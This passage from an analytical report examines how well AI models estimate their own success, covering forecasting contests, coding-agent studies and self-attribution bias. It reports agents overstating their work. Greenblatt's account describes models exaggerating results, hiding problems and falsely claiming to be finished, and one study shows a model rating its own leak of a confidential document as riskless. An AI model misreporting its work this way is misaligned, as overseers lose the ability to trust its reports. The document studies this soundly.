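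Cho and Koshiyama also applied the formula to two other kinds of question, using seven models and ten scenarios. When the models rated the significance of opportunities and risks, all seven scored between +16 and +42. When the models rated how strongly they would recommend an action and its alternative, six of the seven scored between −13 and −70. The researchers infer that a model can be optimistic in one task and cautious in another, and advise users to measure bias separately for each type of task.

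The advice is sensible, but these results support it only weakly, because the two ratings need not add up to 100. An opportunity and a risk can both be significant. Llama 3.3's recommendation score of −70 means that its two ratings added up to about 30, so it recommended neither option strongly. In one pair, the choices were to approve a bike-lane proposal in its current form or to shelve it for further study, and a reader might well prefer to amend it. The salience prompt printed in the appendix asks for three factors, each marked as positive or negative, rather than for ratings.

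### Why a small effect of domain does not show stability

In their main text, Cho and Koshiyama attribute 35.3% of the variance in Skew to differences between models, 24.2% to scenarios and 3.7% to domains. Their appendix, which uses a slightly larger set of pairs, gives 38.6%, 20.0% and 1.4%. They conclude that bias is mainly a property of the model. It may not follow that a model's bias in one domain predicts its bias in another.

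The share for domain doesn't support that, because it measures only whether a domain raises or lowers Skew on average across models. Suppose one model scores +10 on health and −10 on policy, and another scores the reverse. Both domains average zero, so domain explains none of the variance, yet using either model's health score to correct its policy answers would double the error. The researchers' analysis has no term for this interaction between model and domain, so it ends up in the residual share.

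Their scores for six models in each domain are better evidence, and moderately encouraging. The correlation between the models' scores on academic and health scenarios is about 0.95. Sonnet's scores are negative in all six domains, and the other models' scores are positive in almost all of them. The models' ranking is more consistent across domains than the size of their scores. GPT-5.4-mini scores +9.4 on academic scenarios and +19.9 on health, so subtracting the first from the second would remove only half the excess. Haiku scores −0.7 and +6.5, so the same subtraction would make its health answers slightly worse. With ten scenarios per domain, the standard error of each score is roughly 2 to 4 points, so some of this variation is chance. These scores measure only affirmation bias. Testing whether optimism is stable across domains would require true rates in each domain, which the benchmark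 doesn't have.

### What forecasting contests show

Forecasting contests supply the answers that OptimismBench lacks, and the best AI systems now do about as well in them as professional forecasters. In FutureEval, Metaculus's series of contests, a team of the ten best bots answers some of the same questions as ten professionals. On a scale where zero means the teams are equally accurate, the bots scored −20.0 in the second quarter of 2025. In spring 2026, Metaculus reported a score of −1.25 on 99 questions, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports the next score as −0.26, which is statistically indistinguishable from a tie. Four of the ten professionals still beat every individual bot.

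ForecastBench, a benchmark of yes-or-no questions from prediction markets and public data series, gives similar results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (July 2026) reports that the leading systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind are statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The human forecasts date from 2024, so the comparison depends on a statistical extrapolation. The market questions also include the market's price. *The Copier Line*, a critique of the benchmark, calculates that 442 of 527 forecasters did worse than the price they were shown, and that none demonstrably beat it. If a model copies the price, its forecasts reflect the market's bias instead of its own.

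Accuracy scores don't show the direction of a bias, and none of these contests labels outcomes as good or bad. Their results can show a bias towards "yes" or "no", but that mixes affirmation bias with misjudging how often things change. In 2024 the bias was clearly towards "yes". Metaculus' *Can AI Outpredict Humans?* found that events bots gave a 29% chance happened 12% of the time. By the end of that year the best bot was well calibrated, and Metaculus attributed the professionals' remaining lead to better discrimination between events that would happen and events that wouldn't.

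Small models have a much larger bias. Before testing how fake news affects forecasts, Lu and Zhang measured the forecasts of two open models with 7 and 8 billion parameters on 500 ForecastBench questions. Only 15% resolved "yes". The models' mean forecasts were 33% and 42% without news articles and 49% and 48% with them, so the signed bias ranged from +18 to +34 points. Telling the first model to consider base rates and filtering its articles more strictly lowered its mean from 49% to 39%. Lu and Zhang call this an optimism bias, but a high probability isn't optimistic when the outcome is bad, as in their question about whether the cryptocurrency company Tether will become insolvent.

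Nel's Kalshi results suggest a smaller bias in a larger model. Claude Opus 4.5's mean forecast, calculated from the published table, was 44%, and 40% of the questions resolved "yes". This bias of +4 points has a margin of error of about ±5 points, so there may have been no bias. However, the forecasts were too extreme: events that Opus gave about a 5% chance happened 19% of the time, and events it gave about a 95% chance happened 70% of the time.

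The same study shows that an ambiguous prompt can create an apparent bias. Nel asked each model for a yes-or-no answer and for its confidence that the answer was "yes". GPT-5.2 gave a confidence of at least 50% on 299 of the 300 questions, which looks like a bias of about +40 points. But it got 65% of the questions right, whereas answering "yes" almost every time would have got about 40% right, so it must often have answered "no" and then reported its confidence in "no". Nel's finding that GPT-5.2's extended reasoning harms calibration depends on these numbers. Asking only for the probability of a named event avoids the problem.

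Other evidence gives the size of an error but not its direction. According to Metaculus's 2026 review, fitting an intercept and slope to bots' forecasts from the first half of 2025 improved their Brier score on yes-or-no questions by 0.016. If the whole gain came from correcting a uniform bias, that bias was about 13 percentage points (the square root of 0.016). In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts*, Yuan, Alur and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.1 a news search and asked it for the probabilities of ForecastBench events and their opposites. The squared gap between the sum of the two probabilities and 1 averaged 0.047, which corresponds to a gap of about 22 percentage points. Because the gap is squared, this figure doesn't show whether the sums were mostly above or below 1.

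Affirmation bias can be negative as well as positive. Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, put almost 38,000 variations of questions to language models and found that in English they leaned towards "no". *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) reports that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others strongly towards "no". Neither paper tested forecasts, but both give reason to measure each model's bias separately. Bias also depends on the prompt. Metaculus tells its own bots that good forecasters give extra weight to the status quo, so any bias measured in their forecasts is that of the model and prompt combined.

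Forecasting contests also cover subjects very different from a coding agent's claims about its patches. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a forecasting system, criticizes the main benchmarks for including questions on chess players' ratings and podcast rankings.

### The hard-easy effect

People tend to overestimate their performance on hard tasks and underestimate it on easy ones. In 2008 the psychologist Don Moore and the economist Paul Healy explained this hard-easy effect by imperfect information. Someone who isn't sure how a quiz went will guess a score between the true one and the score they would expect on a typical quiz. The guess will be too high if the quiz was hard and too low if it was easy, even if vanity and wishful thinking play no part.

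*Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?* (Xu, Wen and colleagues, 2025) looked for the effect in three models from 2024, using multiple-choice science questions. When GPT-4o gave its confidence together with each answer, it got 95% of high-school biology questions right, with a calibration error of 3 points. On PhD-level chemistry questions it got 35% right, with a calibration error of 48.5 points, nearly all of which must have been overconfidence. Its confidence had fallen far less than its accuracy. Xu and colleagues found that the models adjusted their confidence to difficulty less than people do.

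They also had the models predict how many of ten questions they could answer, without answering them. GPT-4o's error on the hard chemistry questions fell to 16 points. Claude 3 Sonnet's error fell from 56 to 17 points on PhD-level physics but rose from 4 to 17 on college biology, because the new prompt generally lowered the model's confidence, even where it had been about right.

Because of this effect, any single figure for signed bias depends on how hard the questions are. An agent that gives itself a 75% chance on every task is underconfident by 15 points on tasks it completes 90% of the time and overconfident by 25 points on tasks it completes half the time. Companies tend to have good tests for code they understand well, so the patches with known results may be easier than the untested ones. The engineer could then find almost no bias on the old patches even though the agent badly overestimates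 the chance that the new one works.

Forecasts about outside events have the same problem when a model stays too close to 50%. If the true rate is 15% and the model goes halfway to 50%, it states 32.5%, about what the smaller of Lu and Zhang's models gave without news. The model then looks optimistic if the rare event is good and pessimistic if it is bad. Asking about the opposite outcome doesn't help, because the model will state 67.5% where the truth is 85%, and real optimism or pessimism would also produce errors of equal size in opposite directions.

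Balancing the question set helps separate optimism from a tendency to give estimates too close to 50%. Suppose half the good outcomes happen 20% of the time and half happen 80% of the time. A model that moves its estimates halfway toward 50% will state 35% and 65%, and its errors of +15 and −15 points will cancel. A model with 15 points of optimism will be 15 points too high on both halves. Reporting the two halves separately shows which error a model makes.

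Difficulty has to be measured independently of the answers being scored. If tasks are labelled "hard" because the agent failed them, even a perfectly calibrated agent will look overconfident on them, since it gave each one some chance of success. Better measures are the time a skilled person needs or the share of other models that succeed. Both are also available for an untested patch, if the company can estimate how long a programmer would take to write it. The engineer can then at least compare the agent's estimate with its record on old patches of similar difficulty.

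## How models' predictions of their own success compare with results

An agent's claim that its patch will pass a hidden test is much like its claim about a patch that has no test, since both are about its own work and often use the same wording. Records of the testable claims are therefore the closest available evidence on self-assessments that nobody can check. Most of these records show that agents are very overconfident and have little ability to tell good work from bad.

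### Estimates before, during and after the work

Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of changes to real software projects that usually require edits to several files. Agents running GPT-5.2 Codex, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 attempted the tasks. A separate agent running the same model then estimated the probability that the attempt had succeeded. It could read and search the code but not see the test results.

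Before the work, the estimating agent saw only the task and the existing code. During the work, it saw the record of the attempt after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps. After the work, it saw the finished patch, and in one version its instructions were to hunt for bugs before answering. The mean estimates were:

| Model | Actual success | Before | At 25% | At 50% | At 75% | After | After, hunting for bugs |
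|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 35% | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 47% |

With the ordinary prompt, the estimates for finished patches were 38, 55 and 34 points too high. Across all models and methods, 62% of estimates for failed attempts were 70% or higher, while only 11% of estimates for successful attempts were below 30%. Two of the models overrated patches by a different model too, so a preference for their own work can't fully explain the overestimates.

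Seeing the finished patch did not help the models tell success from failure. The AUROC went from 0.62 before the work to 0.58 after it for GPT, from 0.53 to 0.51 for Gemini, and from 0.64 to 0.55 for Claude. All three scores fell, but the differences are well within the margin of error. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible patch distracts a model from how hard the task is. In one task, on the web browser qutebrowser, the agent first estimated a 45% chance of success because it doubted that anyone could find the exact name of a setting without outside documentation. It estimated 82% after seeing a patch whose logic looked sound but which ultimately failed.

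During the work, the estimates mostly fell, but they fell about as much for attempts that succeeded as for those that failed. Claude's fell by an average of 46 points when it succeeded and 38 when it failed. Claude was underconfident by 10 points three-quarters of the way through and overconfident by 34 once the patch was finished. The model and the tasks were the same, and only the evidence and the prompt differed. A company that used the bias measured partway through to correct estimates of finished patches would raise figures that were already far too high.

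### Hunting for bugs

The bug-hunting prompt lowered the estimates for finished patches by 12 to 15 percentage points and raised the cost from $0.23 to $0.52 per patch. One patch was supposed to make a book identifier appear in search results on the site OpenLibrary. The ordinary reviewer judged the one-line addition sensible and estimated an 85% chance of success. The bug-hunting reviewer correctly noted that a later function would still leave the identifier out, and estimated 25%.

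A prompt like this can help in two ways. It may lower every estimate by a similar amount, which improves calibration when most patches fail, but subtracting a constant from every estimate would do the same. Or it may lower the estimates for bad patches more than those for good ones, which makes the estimates better at separating the two. To distinguish these effects, Kaddour and colleagues compared the drop in estimates for patches that passed with the drop for patches that failed.

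For GPT, the drops were 11 and 12 points, so the prompt did little more than subtracting a fixed amount would have done. For Gemini, the drops were 5 and 18 points, and the AUROC rose to 0.57. For Claude, they were 8 and 16 points, and the AUROC rose to 0.64. The prompt appears to have added real signal for these two models, but only 22 of Gemini's patches and 27 of Claude's passed, and neither difference between the drops is statistically significant.

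Asking a second company's model is a poor substitute for hunting for bugs. Before starting work, all three models made the same prediction, pass or fail, on 87% of the tasks, but only 13% of those shared predictions were correct. When they hunted for bugs, they agreed on 44% of the tasks, and 38% of the shared predictions were correct.

### What recalibration leaves

Kaddour and colleagues also applied Platt scaling, the intercept-and-slope formula, to GPT's ordinary estimates for finished patches. This reduced the expected calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for bug hunting. The result appears to strongly support measuring a bias and then correcting for it.

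They do not say whether they fitted and tested the formula on the same 100 tasks. The calibration error they report suggests that they did, or that they used cross-validation, which rotates the tasks between fitting and testing and pools the results. If they had fitted the formula on 50 tasks and tested it on the other 50, the pass rates of the two halves would typically have differed by 7 or 8 points by chance alone, and the calibration error would have been at least about that large.

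Even on new tasks, a very low calibration error would prove little, because assigning 35% to every patch would also achieve it. When a model separates good patches from bad ones as weakly as GPT did here, recalibration moves most of its estimates close to 35%. If the estimates for good and bad patches follow two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.58 means that about two-thirds of the recalibrated estimates would lie between 29% and 41%. Recalibration would improve the Brier score from 0.40 to about 0.22, but assigning 35% to every patch would improve it to 0.23. Nearly all of the improvement therefore comes from the pass rate, which a company can find by counting the patches that pass, without asking the agent for estimates.

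If the agent's estimates carry little information, the correction mostly replaces them with the pass rate of the old, tested patches, which is a serious problem when the claims can't be checked. Suppose GPT's untested patches are easier and 60% of them work. The corrected estimates will still cluster around the tested patches' pass rate of 35%, about 25 points too low. The transfer assumption then amounts to assuming that untested work succeeds as often as tested work, which is close to what the company wanted to find out.

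A less biased estimate may also be less useful, as with Yates's two market analysts. When Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of GPT's estimates from before and after the work, the bias rose to 44 points, but the AUROC was 0.68, the highest for any method they tried. Taking the lower estimate lowered the bias to 29 points and the AUROC to 0.57, although 100 tasks are too few to be sure of the ranking.

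### Which models learn from failure

A company might tell the agent how its earlier work turned out. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) tested this in the second of three experiments.

Models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying them. The researchers switched off extended reasoning because otherwise a model could solve the task in its reasoning before giving an estimate. Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, though most models' estimates separated the tasks they solved from those they failed better than chance. More capable Claude models were less overconfident, but the Llama and GPT families showed no such trend.

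In the second experiment, researchers offered each model nine Python tasks in a row. The model earned $1 if it accepted a task and succeeded, lost $1 if it accepted and failed, and got nothing if it declined. It could see its earlier offers and results. The researchers ran 512 such sequences and chose tasks so that the model had a 50% chance of solving each one, so accepting every offer would earn nothing on average.

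The Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 learned from their failures. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting about half the contracts by the fifth offer, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed its estimates or decisions, and its profit stayed near zero. Claude Opus 4 did worse than every Sonnet model. Even the models that learned estimated their chance of success at more than 50% on average, after repeated results showing that they failed half the time.

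Barkan and colleagues attribute the profits mainly to accepting fewer contracts, since the models' AUROC hardly improved. But declining at random would not have made money, because a random half of the contracts breaks even, just as the full set does. The average profit per offer is half the difference between the share of solvable tasks a model accepts and the share of unsolvable ones it accepts. A model that accepts 65% of solvable tasks and 35% of unsolvable ones earns 15 cents per offer. Correcting bias helps most when, as with the Sonnet models, a model can already tell the two apart to some extent but has been too optimistic to use that ability.

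The models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, so they lost money because those estimates were inflated. They were also risk averse, and a small fall in their estimates led them to decline many more contracts.

In the third experiment, ten models worked through 499 longer tasks from SWE-bench Verified, another set of real software problems, and estimated their chance of success after every action. The Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less so. The Sonnet models quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve, which at first improved their discrimination, but their confidence then slowly rose on the tasks they were failing too. Models that used extended reasoning did no better than those that didn't.

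Barkan and colleagues found the opposite of the falling confidence that Kaddour and colleagues saw in Claude Opus 4.5. The two studies used different models and tasks, and they also asked the question differently. Barkan and colleagues asked the agent doing the work, whereas Kaddour and colleagues had an outside agent inspect an unfinished attempt, using a prompt that mentioned signs of confusion. Nobody has tried both methods on the same attempts, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the prompt.

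### Terminal tasks and the same 88%

More recently, *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested models on tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands, such as configuring a server or repairing a data file. The study compared GLM-5.2, a large open-weight model, with two models small enough to run on a consumer device. Each model read the task description and estimated its chance of success five times before acting. It then made 32 separate attempts at each task, which give a much better measure of its true chance than the single attempt in most studies.

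All three models overestimated their success rates. On the easier of two benchmarks, GLM-5.2 overestimated by 13 points, Tmax-9B by 22 and Qwen3.5-9B by 38. On the harder one, they overestimated by 15, 24 and 41 points. The models' success rates were 10 to 24 points lower on the harder benchmark, and their estimates fell by nearly as much. Subtracting each model's bias on the easier benchmark from its estimate on the harder one would therefore leave an error of only 2 or 3 points. This is encouraging, although both benchmarks contain the same general kind of task.

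After the subtraction, however, the estimates would be little better than assigning every task the model's overall success rate. GLM-5.2's Brier score on the easier benchmark would improve from 0.21 to about 0.19, while using its overall success rate of 73% for every task would score 0.20. For the two small models, the corrected estimates would do no better than the success rate.

On a task that required setting up a web service to check login tokens, GLM-5.2 and Qwen3.5-9B each estimated an 88% chance of success. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of its 32 attempts, while Qwen3.5-9B never succeeded. Both estimates would make sense if the models were judging how feasible the task sounded, with little regard for which model had to do it.

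### Hard tasks and bad attempts

A model's predictions can discriminate between tasks that are harder and easier for it, or between failed and successful attempts at a task. The engineer with an untested patch needs the second kind of discrimination more, because she wants to know whether that patch works.

Hathidara (2026), in *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, trained a 7-billion-parameter model to estimate, at every step, the probability that its current attempt would succeed. The training rewarded estimates that matched the outcome. In simulated household tasks, the calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. From the first step, the trained model's estimates could identify tasks it was likely to fail, but they remained much worse at distinguishing good attempts from bad ones at the same task.

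Hathidara also found that ordinary AUROC figures can overstate how well an agent's confidence predicts its success. Failing attempts tend to run longer, so later steps are more likely to belong to failures. In recorded attempts from three environments, a formula that used only the step number and output length had an AUROC between 0.79 and 0.86, which equaled or exceeded that of the trained agent's confidence in two of the three.

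The hardest test so far removes differences between tasks. For *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) collected pairs of solutions, each pair consisting of two solutions the same model had written for the same programming request, one correct and one wrong. Ten models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, then judged each solution separately. They were right 53% of the time on average, compared with 50% for guessing.

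The models made opposite kinds of error. The four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted between 77% and 95% of the wrong solutions, while the three GPT models rejected between 41% and 58% of the correct ones. Because the GPT models accepted about half of all the solutions, and half were correct, their signed bias was fairly small. They would therefore pass a test for optimism even though their predictions barely distinguished correct solutions from wrong ones.

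These mistakes were unusually hard to catch. Agents had submitted every wrong solution as finished, often after it passed their own tests, so few obvious failures remained. But the claims that the engineer worries about are filtered the same way, because an agent usually fixes any fault it notices before reporting.

Models' internal activations may provide more useful evidence. *Do Agents Know When They Succeed?* (Mammen, Joswin and Medicherla, 2026) used the activations of three open models to predict success better than methods based on the probabilities of the words the models produced. Companies that rent a closed model can't use this approach because they don't have access to its internals.

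### Asking about effort

Researchers can also ask models to rate more than their confidence. In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) had 12 models answer questions from 38 tasks, ranging from coding to moral judgment. After each answer, the model rated seven things from 1 to 10, including its confidence, its ability and the effort the question took. The researchers treated high effort as a sign of likely failure.

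Models' ratings of effort and ability generally predicted errors better than their confidence did. For each model, the best of the seven ratings beat confidence by an average of 7 to 10 points of AUROC, depending on the group of models and the difficulty of the tasks. These figures somewhat overstate the advantage because the best rating was chosen after seeing the results. Effort worked best on tasks that required reasoning. On factual recall, confidence and ability were often better, which makes sense because more work doesn't make a forgotten fact easier to recall.

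Bhattacharyya and colleagues also found that effort ratings were less over-optimistic than confidence ratings, and for some models erred towards pessimism. This finding is weaker, because an effort rating isn't a probability. To compare it with accuracy, they reversed the scale and treated the result as an estimate of success. A model that rated its effort at 5 out of 10 for every question would appear to predict only moderate success, even though its ratings couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The AUROC results don't have this problem, since they depend only on the order of the ratings.

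Still, effort ratings could plausibly be less biased, because the question doesn't name success as an outcome, which leaves less room for affirmation bias, and a low rating isn't obviously the answer everyone hopes for. To use these ratings, a company would have to fit them to the results of past tasks, as it would with stated probabilities.

Models can also use these ratings to decide whether to answer. On the harder tasks, Claude 4.5 Sonnet got 28% right when it had to answer everything. When it could decline, its accuracy on the questions it answered was 32%, and this rose to 35% if it first considered its confidence and 39% if it considered the effort required. Gemini 3.0 Flash's accuracy stayed between 52% and 53% whatever it considered.

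### Whether the gap is shrinking

Some models released in the second half of 2026 are much less overconfident than their predecessors. The clearest example comes from preliminary experiments in *AgentTime* (Ofengenden and Andriushchenko, 2026), a study of how well agents manage their working time. Agents had to rebuild a program from scratch, given only a working copy and its documentation, and then guess their score on hidden tests. Claude Opus 4.8, from May 2026, and GPT-5.5 both overestimated their scores by an average of 20 points. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overestimated its score, sometimes guessing in the mid-90s when it scored below 50. Claude Opus 5, from July, usually underestimated its score, typically by more than 10 points.

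This could be a change in the model's self-knowledge, but the hard-easy effect would also explain the numbers. Opus 4.8 passed 65% of the tests on average, and Opus 5 about 97%. A model that always guessed 85 would be 20 points too high with the first score and 12 points too low with the second. Opus 5 did guess 86 for two runs that scored 99.5 and 96.7. On one program, the PHP source code, Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both guessed around 70 but scored 7 and 14.5. The two Claude models also received differently worded questions, one model during the task and the other after it.

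The more often an agent succeeds, the less room it has to be overconfident. One that succeeds 97% of the time can't be overconfident by more than 3 points. Cuadron and Gupta's main experiment shows the same effect. They gave agents chains of 20 programming requests, each of which built on the code left by the last. An agent that submits its work is in effect claiming that the work is done. Opus 4.8 completed 66% of the requests, Opus 5 completed 81%, and Opus 5.5, from September, completed 84%. The gap between claim and result fell from 34 points to 16 in four months, but Opus 5.5 was still barely better than chance at judging finished solutions.

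Results on question answering are also mixed. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, an audit from September 2026, lists the accuracy of answers at each level of stated confidence. Combining its figures for the easier condition gives Claude Fable 5 a mean confidence of 92% and an accuracy of 89%, a gap small enough to be due to chance. When the evidence was harder to find, the gap was about 8 points. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 98.5% confidence in the easier condition but got 83% right. *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) tested eight models as embodied agents. They expected near-complete success at the start, lowered their forecasts as they worked, and still overestimated the result at the end.

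The gap between predicted and actual success is shrinking for some models on tasks they now do well, but there is much less evidence that models have become better at recognizing their own mistakes. No study has separated improved performance from better recognition of mistakes by asking several generations of models the same questions about the same tasks while holding difficulty constant relative to their ability.

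Bias can change quickly from one model to the next, which is a risk for a company that corrects its agent's claims. If the company had measured a bias of +20 points with Opus 4.8 and kept subtracting 20 points after switching to Opus 5, it would have turned an underestimate of about 10 points into one of about 30. The company has to measure the bias again for every new model, and the next model may be out before it has collected enough results.

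## Why judgements of one's own work may carry extra bias

Measuring the bias again for every new model won't help if the questions don't trigger it. A company might test its agent on neutral questions, such as how much rain will fall next month, because they are easy to find. Those questions would miss any bias that comes from the agent judging its own work, such as a code patch. Its training may never have penalized mistakes about such work, and it may have learned that favorable reports earn approval.

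### Authorship

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested whether models judge an action more favorably when it appears to be their own. They kept the action the same and changed its place in the conversation. In the baseline, a user pastes a patch into a new conversation and asks the model to rate it. In a second version, the patch appears as the model's earlier message, and the user then asks for a rating. In a third, the model writes the patch and rates it in a single reply.

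Ten models generally rated the same action as more correct and less risky when the conversation presented it as their own. Every model showed the bias in at least some settings. In one simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking a confidential document as 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but as 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Large changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer.

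The best evidence comes from patches that the researchers could test. When a model rated the correctness of patches in a new conversation, the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen faulty one, was 0.99. It fell to 0.92 when the patch appeared as the model's earlier message and to 0.89 when the model wrote and rated the patch in one reply, so the share of pairs in the wrong order rose from 1% to as much as 11%. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated patches by GPT-5, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 even if the conversation presented them as Sonnet's own, so the layout of the conversation can't explain the drop by itself.

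These figures come from a single coding test. The AUROC of 0.99 is far above the 0.51 to 0.64 that Kaddour and colleagues found for finished patches, so these patches were probably much easier to judge. The drop from 0.99 is better evidence of how authorship affects judgement than the 0.99 itself is of how well agents review code.

Telling a model that it had written a patch had little effect on its ratings. In new conversations, average ratings typically stayed within half a point out of ten, whether the prompt named the model itself, another model or nobody as the author. Khullar and colleagues infer that models recognize their own work, but don't know how. Giving a model more room to reason didn't consistently reduce the bias.

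The effect was weaker and less consistent when models judged work they hadn't produced. In a test with essays on ethical questions, seven of the ten models rated the essays as more harmful when the conversation presented the essays as the model's own work.

Ratings rose most for incorrect code, so subtracting the average increase would not correct each rating. Suppose an agent gives good patches an 85% chance of working and bad ones 40% when it rates them in a new conversation, but 88% and 65% after writing them itself. If half the patches are bad, authorship raises the average rating by 14 points. Subtracting 14 points gives 74% and 51%, which restores the average but leaves good patches rated 11 points lower than in the new conversation and bad ones 11 points higher. The average increase also depends on the share of bad patches. If only a fifth are bad, it is about 7 points, so a company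 that measured it on mostly good work would correct too little on worse work.

This bias is easy to measure without knowing the correct answers. The engineer can ask the agent about the untested patch in the conversation where it wrote the patch, ask again in a new conversation, and compare the answers. She can also avoid the bias by using only the second answer. But the separate reviewing agents in Kaddour and colleagues' experiments were still very overconfident, so a much larger bias can remain even in a new conversation.

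### What training rewards

Training can remove bias on questions that people can score while leaving it elsewhere. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) offers a theory of calibration that helps explain how.

Semantic calibration concerns the meaning of a model's answers rather than their wording. To measure it, researchers asked a model the same question 50 times and grouped answers with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted together. The share of answers in the largest group is the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers give 1346 as the date of a battle, the confidence is 70%. A model is semantically calibrated if, on questions where its confidence is 70%, its most common answer is right 70% of the time.

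The researchers ran more than 650 experiments with trivia and mathematics questions. Base models were nearly always well calibrated when they answered directly, and small models did about as well as large ones. Models trained further as assistants were often miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident.

The theory starts from the penalty used to train a base model, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that actually came next. Suppose the model's confidence is 70% on a set of questions but it gets only 60% of them right. If we treat all other answers as one group, its average penalty is 0.696, and lowering its confidence to 60% would reduce the penalty to 0.673. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense exactly when no adjustment of this kind would reduce its penalty. They then assume, with only partial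 proofs, that training finds any such improvement that is easy to learn.

An improvement is easy to learn only if the model can predict, before writing, how likely it is to give each answer. This is plausible for a trivia question but not for a long calculation. As the theory predicts, base models became miscalibrated on mathematics when they reasoned step by step. The researchers also trained small add-ons to predict a model's distribution of answers from the question alone, and the models for which this worked best tended to be the best calibrated. This test doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so in principle it could hint at calibration on questions nobody can check. But the theory covers only base models, on questions similar to their training data.

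Reinforcement learning, in which a model practices tasks and a grader rewards good results, doesn't have the same effect. Suppose there is a 70% chance that the battle took place in 1346 and a 30% chance that it took place in 1347. A model that gives the two dates in those proportions will be right 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), while one that always says 1346 will be right 70% of the time, so rewarding correct answers favors always saying 1346. The model's confidence, measured by repeated sampling, then rises to 100%, while its accuracy is only 70%.

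Nakkiran and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning by reinforcement learning systematically breaks calibration, but their cleanest comparison tested direct preference optimization, an alternative to reinforcement learning. They compared three versions of one 7-billion-parameter model: the base model, one trained further on example answers, and one also trained with direct preference optimization on preferences between pairs of answers. Only the last was badly miscalibrated. The other assistants they tested had been through several kinds of training, which makes it hard to isolate the cause.

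When assistants reasoned step by step, they were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on a set of mostly competition problems. A correction fitted to the first set would therefore worsen their overconfidence on the second.

These results concern how often a model repeats an answer, which can differ from its stated confidence. A model that always answers 1346 can still report being only 70% sure. Even so, the theory gives no reason to expect calibrated self-assessments from coding agents, which reason at length and usually learn through reinforcement learning.

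### How a good score can stop being informative

A developer can try to correct a model's stated probabilities by rewarding the model for a good Brier score on tasks with known results. This penalizes overconfidence about a patch that has tests, but it can't directly penalize overconfidence about a patch without tests, because there is no outcome to score. Better calibration on tested patches may still carry over to untested ones, but the reward doesn't guarantee it.

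Suppose three models have biases of +10, +20 and +30 points on checkable questions, and +15, +25 and +35 on unverifiable self-assessments. The bias on checkable questions shows which model is most biased, and subtracting it from the self-assessments leaves an error of only 5 points for each model. The developer then trains all three models on checkable questions until their bias there is zero. If this lowers the bias of their self-assessments by 5 points, those are still 10, 20 and 30 points too high. But the measured bias is now zero for every model, so it no longer shows which one is most biased, and subtracting it does not reduce the error.

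A score near zero is therefore better evidence when the developer never trained the model on such questions. A milder form of the same problem arises when a company tries many prompts and keeps the one with the smallest measured bias. Part of the improvement may apply only to the questions the company used to choose the prompt.

### Overselling work that is hard to check

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research thinks the way developers grade difficult work has made models misleading about it. His *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026) draws mainly on his own use of Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. The models exaggerated what they had achieved, played down problems, and sometimes stopped early and said they had finished when they clearly hadn't. This happened mostly on large or difficult tasks that differed from ordinary programming and that no simple program could check.

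Greenblatt calls the pattern "apparent-success-seeking". If a grader can't tell whether work is good, training rewards work that looks good, and a model can learn to make its work look good whether or not it is. He compares this behavior to motivated reasoning in people and doesn't think the models are plotting anything. He has not seen Anthropic's models lie in a clear and obviously intentional way.

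If he is right, bias is smallest where people can measure it. An agent might overestimate its success by 5 points on patches with tests and by 25 on work that nobody can check. Subtracting 5 points from its estimates for the uncheckable work would leave an error of 20, and the company would wrongly believe it had corrected the bias.

The evidence is one expert's experience and includes no scored forecasts. Greenblatt also says he often pushes models to the limit of their abilities, so his hard-to-check tasks tend to be hard in other ways too. The hard-easy effect would produce overestimates on such tasks even if somebody checked every result. Some people told him that Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, oversells its work less. He thought there was about a 70% chance that the behavior he described would be greatly reduced within a year, but he expected something similar to persist on tasks that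 are very hard to check and on which experts often disagree.

A reader of Redwood Research's blog asked how to distinguish a model that misrepresents its work from one that can't assess it accurately. The reader argued that recognizing that one lacks an ability is itself an ability, and that today's models largely lack it. Greenblatt acknowledges that in many of his examples it isn't clear whether the model was misaligned or just not capable enough.

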